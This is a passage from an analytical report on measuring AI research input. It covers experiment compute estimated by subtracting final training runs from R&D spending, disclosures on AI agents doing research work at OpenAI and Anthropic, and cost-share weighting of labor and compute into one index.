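| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

Final runs are a small part of the total, so errors in their estimated cost have a limited effect on the remainder. If final runs cost twice as much as estimated, the remainder would fall by 11% for OpenAI and 29% for MiniMax.

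MiniMax's higher share could mean that a company behind the frontier needs fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders. Denain and Wu call the evidence for this explanation inconclusive, since Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only estimate as between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' training runs, the share is 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

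Sources also disagree about the period that MiniMax's total covers. Epoch AI's spending breakdown gives $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for those quarters plus the last quarter of 2024. They can't both be right unless MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in late 2024. If it spent a normal amount then, final runs took less than 22.6% of the total.

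Z.ai's remainder is probably too low. Its disclosed spending includes fees to outside computing providers but not the cost of hardware it owns or leases itself, while the estimate for final runs covers training on any hardware.

The same subtraction for Anthropic would require knowing how much compute its models took to train. If final runs took 10–23% of its $4.1 billion, as at the other three companies, the remainder in 2025 was $3.2–3.7 billion. For the other large developers, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates only total capacity at the end of 2025: the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s for Google DeepMind, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory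 and its other businesses.

### Developers that measure their own experiments

A developer can add up the compute it spent on experiments from its own records. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports these totals for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours. Development, which includes failed runs, ablations and tests of training settings, took 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total. For Moshi, a speech model, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that training the final version caused about 4% of the project's environmental impact.

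The Olmo 3 figure falls within the 77–90% that Denain and Wu found for everything other than final runs. The agreement is encouraging, but Morrison and colleagues counted chip time on one family of models, while Denain and Wu's company totals are in dollars and include research unrelated to any released model.

In Olmo 3's detailed records, the split between development and final runs also varies by training stage. Development took 68.5% of pretraining compute but 97.5% of the compute for mid-training, a later stage that uses carefully selected data. An earlier study led by Morrison, of models trained mainly by pretraining, put development at about half of all compute. Applying that ratio to Olmo 3's final pretraining runs would underestimate its pretraining development compute by more than half. The ratio of experiments to final runs is likely to keep changing as companies add training stages.

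### How reliable is OpenAI's total?

The $5 billion for OpenAI comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. Reporters who saw them described $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users) and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Amortizing a cost means spreading it over the years in which the company expects to benefit from it. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, so it treated the $1 billion as half of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year.

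| Treatment of the $1 billion | Total R&D compute | Remainder after final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Take it as the full amount | $4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Assume a two-year schedule | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Assume a four-year schedule | $7 billion | $6.5 billion |

Doubling the $1 billion also assumes that none of it was for compute bought in 2023. If OpenAI had spent $0.5 billion on research compute in 2023 and charged half of that to 2024, its 2024 spending would be $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion.

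The choice of schedule also affects estimates of growth. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's R&D compute at about $9 billion in 2025, based on a projection in the press. That is 1.8-fold growth from $5 billion, but only 1.3-fold growth from $7 billion.

### The 1:3 ratio of research to training

A very different estimate is based on the same documents. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, which matches the $1 billion and $3 billion above. They then added up each company's training compute by year from a database of released models and divided by three to get research compute.

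"Training" means different things in the ratio and in the database. The database covers only final runs, which cost OpenAI about $0.48 billion. The $3 billion in the company's accounts must include much more, probably large trial runs and models that it never released. Dividing $0.48 billion by three gives $0.16 billion for research, while subtracting final runs from all R&D compute gives $4.5 billion, 28 times as much. Cheryl Wu is an author of both estimates, and the subtraction is the later one.

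A constant error of 28-fold would not affect growth rates. But using a fixed ratio assumes that research compute grows at the same rate as training compute, and the two can move in opposite directions. GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's R&D spending rose by about 80% between 2024 and 2025. If an analyst extended the series to 2025 and final runs became smaller overall, the estimates would show research compute falling in a year when OpenAI probably ran many more experiments. Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables.

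### Synthetic data and unreleased models

Besides experiment compute, the remainder after subtraction includes any compute that runs AI research agents, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate input. It also includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples written by an AI model).

As with data from contractors, finding a better recipe for generating data is research, but the bulk production that follows is not. Morrison and colleagues left data generation out of their development total, partly because it used 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, which can't simply be added to H100 hours. Their estimates of carbon emissions offer a rough common scale. Development emitted 2,757 tonnes of carbon dioxide, data generation 675, and all the final runs 647. Research therefore accounts for 68% of the total if it includes only development, or 84% if it also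 includes data generation.

An unreleased model is also hard to classify. It may be a failed experiment, a finished product the company decided not to sell, or a teacher whose outputs train a smaller model. Subtraction puts all of these in the remainder, along with any model released after the matching period ends. If OpenAI had paid for another $500 million run in 2024 and released the result in late 2025, final runs' true share of spending would be 20% instead of 10%.

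These choices distort estimates most when companies change how they develop models. If a company starts training a large teacher model for every small model it releases, its apparent experiment compute will jump even if its researchers test no more ideas than before. Reporting compute for synthetic data and teacher models separately would show how much of the growth comes from them.

### Dollars and operations

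The same spending on experiments can correspond to different numbers of operations, depending on how fully the chips are utilized. At $2 per H100-hour, $4.5 billion buys 2.25 billion hours. The chip's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so those hours yield about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at 20% utilization and 2.8 × 10^27 at 35%.

Experiments usually have lower utilization than final runs. Chips sit idle between trials, jobs fail and researchers stop to look for bugs, whereas engineers plan a final run to keep the chips busy. If OpenAI's experiments ran at 20% utilization and its final runs at 35%, final runs accounted for 9.6% of the money but about 16% of the operations.

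Operations track the number of experiments researchers can run more closely than chip-hours do, because chip-hours include time when chips are idle. But operations can also rise because of better software. Suppose better software raises the utilization of a laboratory's experiments from 20% to 35% over two years. Its experiment compute, measured in operations, will grow by an extra 0.28 log units a year with no extra spending. If the same software also speeds up final runs, an analyst who measures algorithmic efficiency by cost will count the improvement in both input and output. Chip-hours avoid this problem, as long as the analyst adjusts for differences in chip speed.

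Compute estimates can also be off by a factor of two if they mix 8-bit and 16-bit figures. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit arithmetic, which uses less precise numbers and runs about twice as fast on an H100 as the 16-bit arithmetic behind the figures above. Combining an 8-bit peak speed with utilization measured against the 16-bit peak therefore overstates the number of operations.

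### Growth in spending and in quantity

For a growth rate, the useful identity is

growth of compute = growth of spending − growth of its price

AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). On that trend, compute grows faster than spending by 0.26 log units a year. A company that doubles its budget in a year gets 2.6 times as much compute.

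The growth rates for compute spending reported in the news are usually for a whole company. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Those totals include compute used to serve customers, and its share has been changing. At OpenAI, R&D fell from about 74% of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025.

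| Measure of OpenAI's compute | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Log growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | $5 billion | $9 billion | 1.8-fold | 0.59 |
| R&D spending, adjusted for 30% better value | – | – | 2.3-fold | 0.85 |
| Total spending | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4-fold | 0.87 |
| Power capacity at the end of the year | 0.6 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts | 3.2-fold | 1.15 |
| H100-equivalents at the end of the year | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5-fold | 1.51 |

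The adjusted R&D figure, 0.85, is the most relevant to research input, though it relies on weak spending data for 2024 and a projection for 2025. Using the growth of the whole chip fleet instead would nearly double it. Part of the difference is timing, because chips that arrive in December count fully toward capacity at the end of the year but add very little to that year's spending. Excluding final runs makes little difference. If OpenAI spent between $0.3 billion and $1 billion on them in 2025, the remainder grew by 0.57 to 0.66 before adjusting for price.

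Two estimates of a fleet's size can be close at a given date but imply different growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes two models of OpenAI's capacity, one based on electrical power and one on spending. The power model gives 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, which is 4.5-fold growth. The spending model gives 506,000 and 1.64 million, which is 3.2-fold growth. These growth estimates differ by a third of a natural log unit. Epoch AI regards the two models' capacity estimates as reasonably consistent, given the wide error bars, and prefers the power model.

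Prices don't always fall, either. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year, as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for scarce chips. Anthropic's contracts show how higher prices can distort a spending series. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. About $5 billion of that was for short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. If they cost 50% more, the $9.9 billion bought only as much as $8.2 billion would have at long-term prices.

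Rising prices and rising customer use can together make spending grow much faster than R&D compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose 3.8-fold, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, so serving customers probably took a rising share of the compute. If the R&D share fell from 60% to 40% and Anthropic paid 30% more per unit of compute, its R&D compute only doubled, which is about half the growth in spending. Nobody outside the company knows the real share or price, but these values are plausible.

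Comparisons between companies also need to correct for differences in who pays for cloud providers' compute. Anthropic pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to its models, and counts it as an expense, but before 2026 OpenAI didn't pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks this difference could change a company's total by 10–25%. None of this compute is used for research, so an analyst who starts from R&D spending doesn't need to make the correction.

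### Counting near-frontier experiments

All these measures treat a unit of compute as equally useful no matter when a laboratory uses it. But an experiment that was large in 2020 is tiny by today's standards, and some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. If researchers need to test ideas at close to full size, a useful experiment takes more compute as frontier models grow.

Whitfill and Wu offer a unit that allows for this, which they also use in one of their two regressions:

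E = x · (research compute / compute of a frontier training run)

The ratio in parentheses is the number of full-size training runs that the research compute is enough for. The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If an experiment at one thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. Algorithmic progress doesn't change the ratio, because a better method reduces the compute needed for an experiment and for a full-size run by the same proportion.

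With x constant,

growth of E = growth of research compute − growth of frontier training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If a laboratory's research compute quadruples every year, it grows 64-fold over three years, but the number of near-frontier experiments the laboratory can run (E) stays flat or falls by as much as half, because each experiment needs more compute.

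Whitfill and Wu's data can't show whether this happened. They set research compute to one third of training compute in every year, so their E is constant.

OpenAI's recent history suggests that the true ratio has changed. If the company's research compute grew 2.3-fold from 2024 to 2025, the growth of E depends on which training run counts as the frontier run. If it was GPT-4.5 in both years, E also grew 2.3-fold. If it was GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-5 took half as much compute as GPT-4.5 (an invented figure), E grew 4.6-fold. If the compute used for the frontier run grew 4.5-fold, in line with the long-run trend, E fell by about half. An analyst who uses this unit should therefore choose the frontier run by the same rule every year, such as the largest training run to date.

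The case for dividing by the frontier run is strongest for techniques whose value depends on scale, such as methods that keep very large runs stable. It is weaker for techniques that researchers can test with little compute, and about half of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s to develop. Researchers may also be getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. If x rises tenfold while the ratio stays the same, E rises tenfold, so holding x constant would hide a real improvement in what researchers can learn from experiments.

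A compromise is to assume that the compute needed for a useful experiment rises with model size, but less than proportionally:

growth of useful experiments = growth of research compute − ρ · growth of frontier training compute

Here ρ is 0 if experiments can stay small and 1 if they must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. When both kinds of compute quadruple each year, the number of useful experiments grows by 1.39 log units a year at ρ = 0, by 0.69 at ρ = 0.5 and not at all at ρ = 1. No public data determine ρ. A laboratory could estimate it from its own records by checking how large an experiment had to be each year for its result to hold reliably in the final run.

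## Counting research work done by AI agents

Until recently, an analyst could leave AI out of the labor count. Whitfill and Wu's data stop in 2024, and they could reasonably assume that AI had contributed nothing before 2025, but that assumption stopped holding soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, compares the running time of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, with the working time of the company's research staff. The agents' total running time was shorter than the staff's working time before June 2026, but 3.1 times as long by mid-August. Headcount and payroll data do not include this added labor.

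Much of the research work that agents do is routine, such as fixing code and monitoring training runs, and OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. But agents have begun to contribute ideas. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI staff said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

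### What the laboratories disclose

Tadepalli points out that each developer reports different statistics, with no common measure. Three disclosures from 2026 come closest to measuring research work done by AI agents, and each needs some explanation.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less. The growth figure alone doesn't show whether it ended at 1% or at 50%, which would have very different effects on total research input.

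In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic divided its research and development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and relied partly on its own models to rate Claude's role.

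The ratings may be too generous, since a Claude model is judging Claude's work. For a growth rate, using the same model every month matters more than whether it is generous, because switching to a more lenient one could raise the index with no change in the work. Fixed weights also prevent the index from changing just because staff divide their time differently. Suppose coding takes half of staff time, and Claude leads all of it but no other work. If staff then need to spend only a fifth of their time on coding, an index with up-to-date weights falls from 50% to 20%, although Claude is doing at least as much as before.

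In November, OpenAI reported how often agents completed researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks estimated at four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. For similar figures in its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded and left out cases the classifier couldn't decide.

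Researchers also changed what they delegated, which alone can change the overall success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of them, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% even if agents got no better at either.

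The November report also valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day.

### Four possible units

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research inference compute | Laboratories can meter it | Ignores improvements in the models |
| Cost of that compute | Comparable with pay | Moves with prices |
| Tasks completed | Leaves out failed work | Tasks differ in size and value |
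| Human hours replaced | Same unit as human labor | Someone has to estimate the hours |

Compute is the easiest measure for a laboratory to record, but the same chips do more research each year as models improve. Tadepalli's model therefore multiplies the compute that runs agents by the amount of research each unit of compute can do, which gives a number of researcher-equivalents. If the compute doubles and the work per unit triples, AI labor grows sixfold, or by 1.79 natural log units, of which compute accounts for only 0.69. If the tripling comes from an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, any error in that estimate affects both output and input.

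Counting tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, has the same weakness. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. That count gives tokens equal weight whether they come from a small model or the best one available, and whether they end up in a discarded draft or the final code.

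To calculate how much work agents completed, an analyst needs the number of tasks and their length as well as the success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 three-hour tasks in March, of which agents finish 23%, and 5,000 in October, of which they finish 46%. The finished work grows tenfold, from 690 human hours to 6,900. A factor of two comes from the higher success rate and a factor of five from more delegation, which an analyst can't determine from the published rates.

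Human hours replaced are the best unit in principle, because they can be added directly to a count of staff. They should be calculated as the time people would have needed to do the work, minus the time they spent writing instructions, checking results and repairing mistakes. The time spent on this supervision can be large. OpenAI found that in the six months before its September report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time, which would show how many hours go to supervision.

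The agents' own running time is a poor substitute. By October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. An agent may finish a two-hour job in ten minutes, or run all night and produce nothing useful. Hours also lose value when agents can do only some of the work. In Tadepalli's model, research tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The model's elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace another, is 0.61, and values below 1 mean complements. If agents could do a share α of the tasks and their labor were unlimited, research output would rise by at most

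(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − 0.61))

With α at 0.26, that is 2.2-fold. Anthropic's 26% is a rough match for α, since Claude still works under supervision, but it shows why 5.7 agent workdays are unlikely to be worth 5.7 extra researchers.

### What $2,400 a day buys

At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, or $876,000 if researchers leave agents running on weekends and the daily figure covers every day of the year. *The OpenAI Pay Ratchet Effect* (Redmond, 2026) gives median pay of $538,860, apparently before stock awards. Anthropic's cost per employee, including stock, was almost $1.3 million at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. So at list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost about as much as a salary, though probably less than a full pay package.

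However, OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models. The list price, which outside developers pay, also has to cover profit, customer support and spare chips for busy hours. When its own researchers use the models, OpenAI pays only for chips, power and upkeep. If that comes to 40% of the list price (an invented figure), the $600,000 becomes $240,000.

The higher figure can be defended when chips are scarce, because OpenAI can't sell the chip time its agents use, and the lost revenue may be close to the list price. This is a fair measure of what the company gives up, but salaries and experiment compute are usually recorded at what the company paid. An analyst comparing agent work with these two should value all three in the same way.

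A constant markup doesn't affect the growth rate, but prices change. If OpenAI halves its list price, the same amount of use appears to shrink by half. If researchers move to a more expensive model, spending rises even when they delegate no more work. Valuing each month's use at one set of prices, with an adjustment for model quality, solves this.

The median can also mislead. Tunguz, a technology investor, puts the median researcher's spending on agents at $14 a day in late March, more than $600 by mid-August and $2,400 in October. This growth is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But the $14 median mostly shows that half of the researchers hardly used agents in March. Early enthusiasts may already have been spending heavily, in which case total use grew more slowly than the median.

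Total use depends on the average, which was well above the median. In August, the top tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 a day, which adds more than $700 to the average. The next four tenths each used at least $600, which adds at least another $240. The average was therefore above $940, more than 1.5 times the median. From mid-August to October, the median quadrupled, while agents' running time per researcher grew only about 1.8-fold, from 3.1 workdays to 5.7. Either increase could be reported as "growth in agent use", but they differ by 0.8 log units over about two months.

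Even an exact cost for AI work can't be converted into a single number of researchers, because researchers' pay varies so much. Epoch AI estimates that AI researchers earn from about $50,000, for a postdoc, to more than $30 million. At those rates, AI work costing $600,000 could count as 12 researchers or as a fiftieth of one. Cost is more useful for weighting AI work in an index of all research input, where each part counts in proportion to spending.

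### Does eight times the code mean eight times the research?

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research labor rose by less than that, because researchers also choose questions, design experiments and interpret results. The size of the true gain is disputed.

One way to work it out uses a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs behind it. Let C be the amount of code a researcher writes, N the amount of other work, and a the share of time that coding took before AI. A common choice is

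research output = C^a · N^(1−a)

Under this equation, researchers who want to produce as much as possible keep dividing their time in the same proportions when coding gets faster. N stays the same, C rises eightfold, and output rises by a factor of 8^a. If coding took half of their time, a is 0.5 and output rises by a factor of about 2.8.

The equation assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1 between coding and other work. A more general version allows other values. If AI makes coding s times as fast per hour, then

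gain in research output = [a · s^(σ−1) + 1 − a]^(1/(σ−1))

increase in code = s^σ · (gain in research output)^(1−σ)

Setting the increase in code to 8 and a to 0.5 gives the following results.

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9-fold |

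The gain barely changes, because researchers shift their time between coding and other work. If code is useful only alongside other work (σ = 0.5), they spend less time on it, so producing eight times as much code takes an enormous speedup. If code can replace other work (σ = 2), they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speedup is enough. In the extreme case where each piece of other work needs a fixed amount of code, code output could at most double, which is inconsistent with the eightfold rise.

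The result is much more sensitive to a. It falls to 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time and rises to 4.3 if it took 70%.

The main objection is that a line of code in 2026 is worth less than a line in 2023. In an earlier trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. People also ask agents for things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an extra chart or a tool they use once. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has almost no value, the eightfold rise in code shrinks to 2.7-fold, and the gain in research output shrinks to 1.6-fold. Some of the code is also for products, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, rather than research.

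The calculation could also be too low because it assumes that AI helps only with code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. A gain of about twofold seems a reasonable reading of the code figure, but an analyst should use a range of 1.5 to 3 in the rest of the estimate.

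### From speedups to research input

Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids the problem of wordy code, but their answers can be inaccurate. METR (2026) judged that the staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, citing its sample size, question framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. In METR's earlier trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Using their answers to measure research input would have added an error of about 0.4 log units.

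OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents multiply research labor by 1/0.6, or 1.67. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they measure the agents' contribution in the right unit, research labor.

Converting the other disclosures into the same unit shows how little they agree.

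| Disclosure | Conversion | Multiple of human labor | Log increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of work (Anthropic, August) | 1/(1 − 0.26) | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Staff would trade away 40% of headcount (OpenAI, November) | 1/(1 − 0.40) | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| $600,000 of agent use against $538,860 of pay (OpenAI, October) | 1 + 1.11 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Eight times the code (Anthropic, second quarter) | 8^0.5 | 2.8 | 1.04 |
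| 5.7 agent workdays per researcher (OpenAI, October) | 1 + 5.7 | 6.7 | 1.90 |

These figures come from two companies at different times, so they needn't match exactly, but a range from 0.30 to 1.90 is far too wide for timing to explain. The last row is the least credible because it counts every hour of running time as an hour of skilled work. The first may be too low because it leaves out Claude's help with the other 74% of the work and assumes people spend no more time on research than they did before.

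A speedup also differs from an increase in staff. If all researchers worked twice as fast and nothing else held them back, progress would be twice as fast. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by only 2^λ. A twofold speedup is therefore equivalent to having 2^(1/λ) times as many researchers, or four times as many if λ is 0.5. Entering the speedup as a doubling of R understates input whenever λ is below 1.

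Estimates of how much AI speeds up overall progress don't measure labor input. Anthropic argued that doubling its overall pace would require a productivity gain about ten times what it had observed, which would be roughly 40-fold given the fourfold gain it had reported for its staff. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up labor fivefold would be enough. If progress rises as a power of labor speed, the exponent is 0.19 on Anthropic's view and 0.43 on Redwood's. They disagree about how much a shortage of compute holds researchers back, which should affect how inputs are combined but not the size of the labor input.

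Using measured acceleration as an input would be circular. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had recently been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This acceleration is a measure of research output, so including it in research input R and then dividing progress by R would mean dividing progress partly by itself.

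### Entering AI work once

An analyst can count the same AI work as better labor, because it makes each researcher more productive, or as compute, because it runs on the laboratory's chips. The analyst can also count it as a separate input.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers in both years, and in the second year its agents do as much work as another 500 people. Multiplying the number of researchers by a productivity gain of 1.5 gives 1,500. Adding 500 AI researchers to the original 1,000 also gives 1,500, so either method shows labor growing by 0.41 log units. Doing both counts the agents' work twice and gives 2,000, or growth of 0.69 log units.

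Agents' work can easily be counted twice, once as its own entry and again as experiment compute, because subtracting final training runs from a company's R&D compute leaves the compute used to run agents in the remainder. Suppose experiments use 100 units of compute in the first year and 200 in the second, when running agents takes another 50. The natural log of experiment compute grows by 0.69, but the log of the remainder grows by 0.92. An analyst who gives AI work its own entry has to subtract those 50 units from the remainder. Experiments that agents launch still count as experiment compute.

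Weighting researchers by pay can count the agents' work twice. If a laboratory raises salaries because researchers with agents get more done, its payroll already includes part of the agents' contribution. The measure of human input should therefore be a headcount weighted by fixed pay rates.

Counting AI agents' work as a separate input is best when the data allow it, because that work is growing far faster than either staff or experiment compute, and merging it with one of them hides where the growth came from. This requires knowing the share of research spending that goes to agents and how much their work has grown. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish data including spending shares and direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced.

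## Combining labor and compute into one index

In one year, a laboratory's staff might grow by 0.85 log units, its experiment compute by 1.3, and its AI work by far more. To combine these into one growth rate for research input, R, an analyst has to weight each input, usually by its share of research spending.

### Why spending shares can serve as weights

Suppose a laboratory spends $33 million a year on researchers and $67 million on compute. One percent more researchers would cost $0.33 million, and one percent more compute would cost $0.67 million. If the laboratory spends its money well, an extra dollar buys the same amount of research on either input. Otherwise it could get more research by moving money from one input to the other. So one percent more compute must add about twice as much research as one percent more researchers.

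Cunningham and colleagues derive the general rule. Write X_i for the quantity of input i and p_i for its price. A laboratory that minimizes the cost of a given amount of research buys each input until

p_i = μ · ∂R/∂X_i

where μ is the cost of one more unit of research. Multiplying both sides by X_i and dividing by total spending gives the input's cost share, S_i:

S_i = p_i·X_i / Σ p_j·X_j = (∂R/∂X_i)·X_i / Σ (∂R/∂X_j)·X_j

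If doubling every input doubles R, the last denominator equals R, by a result known as Euler's theorem. The cost share then equals the input's elasticity, meaning the percentage by which R rises when that input rises by 1%. Growth in R is the sum of each input's growth times its elasticity, so

g_R = Σ S_i · g_i

The doubling assumption applies to R, which measures research effort rather than discoveries. A laboratory twice the size probably won't make twice as many discoveries, but the exponent λ in the law of motion already allows for that.

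The assumption that laboratories minimize costs is harder to defend. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even if a laboratory chooses its inputs badly, its spending reflects what it believes each input is worth. That belief is useful evidence, but if every laboratory overvalues chips, the index will give compute too much weight.

### Deflating total spending

The same growth rate can come from total research spending. Spending is price times quantity for each input, so its growth splits into two parts:

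g_spend = Σ S_i · (growth of p_i) + Σ S_i · g_i

The second sum is g_R, the growth of research input. An analyst can therefore calculate it by subtracting the growth of an input price index from the growth of spending, without counting chips or people.

Finding a suitable price index is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing one fits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. Suppose research spending grows by 1.00 a year in logs and compute makes up 67% of it. In the same log units, the price of compute falls by 0.26 a year and pay for the same work rises by an assumed 0.10.

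| Price index | Yearly change in prices | Growth of research input |
|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide wages | +0.04 | 0.96 |
| Compute and researchers' pay, weighted by spending | −0.14 | 1.14 |
| Compute alone | −0.26 | 1.26 |

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish their yearly research spending and a price index that the laboratories build themselves. Outsiders are beginning to get the spending figures. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, reports $19.18 billion of research and development costs for 2025 from audited documents. An analyst would have to subtract the cost of final training runs from that total and would still need a price index, which depends on the same spending shares as the weighted sum of quantities.

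### A worked index for OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill used the weighted sum for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They put compute growth at 1.3 a year, staff growth at 0.85 and compute's share of spending at 0.67:

g_R = 0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85 = 1.15

Research input therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year. Their range for the share ran from 0.59 to 0.75, which gives 1.12 to 1.19.

The 0.59 comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Ho and Whitfill got about 0.75 after excluding non-research staff, adding stock compensation and counting a broader set of research costs. The 0.67 is the average of the two.

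The $1 billion figure is probably too low for research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute that year, or about $4.5 billion excluding final training runs. With salaries at $700 million, compute's share of the total is 0.87.

But salaries leave out stock. If salaries make up 40% of compensation, as Whitfill and Wu assumed in their wage series, OpenAI's staff cost $1.75 billion and compute's share falls to 0.72. If only half of that $1.75 billion was for research, the share rises to 0.84.

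These corrections have little effect on the index. Its growth rate must lie between those of its two parts, and changing the share by 0.1 moves it by only 0.045. Even a share of 0.87 gives a growth rate of 1.24.

Errors in the growth rates matter more. Ho and Whitfill took their compute growth rate of 1.3 from OpenAI's yearly compute spending. If that rate measures growth in dollars, the quantity of compute grew by about 1.56 because chip prices fell, and the index rises to 1.33. But OpenAI's research and development compute, adjusted for prices, seems to have grown by only about 0.85 between 2024 and 2025. Staff grew at the same rate, so the index would be 0.85 whatever the shares of labor and compute.

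Cunningham and colleagues did not need to choose a compute share because they assumed that staff and experiment compute both triple every year. In their sources, staff grows two- to threefold a year and chips 3.3-fold. With staff growth of 2.5-fold and a compute share of 0.67, the index rises by 1.10 natural-log units a year, which is also a tripling. However, the chip figure is for the world's total AI computing capacity, and the compute that laboratories use for experiments may have grown faster or slower.

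### Spending at other laboratories

Later accounts from other companies give a rough check on the share. The table compares the OpenAI figures with Epoch AI's breakdowns for three companies. The last column excludes final training runs, using the estimates from the subtraction method and, for Anthropic, the assumption that these runs took 10–23% of the compute.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute share | Share without final runs |
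|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, "research" compute only | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 59% | – |
| OpenAI, 2024, all R&D compute | $5.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 88% | 87% |
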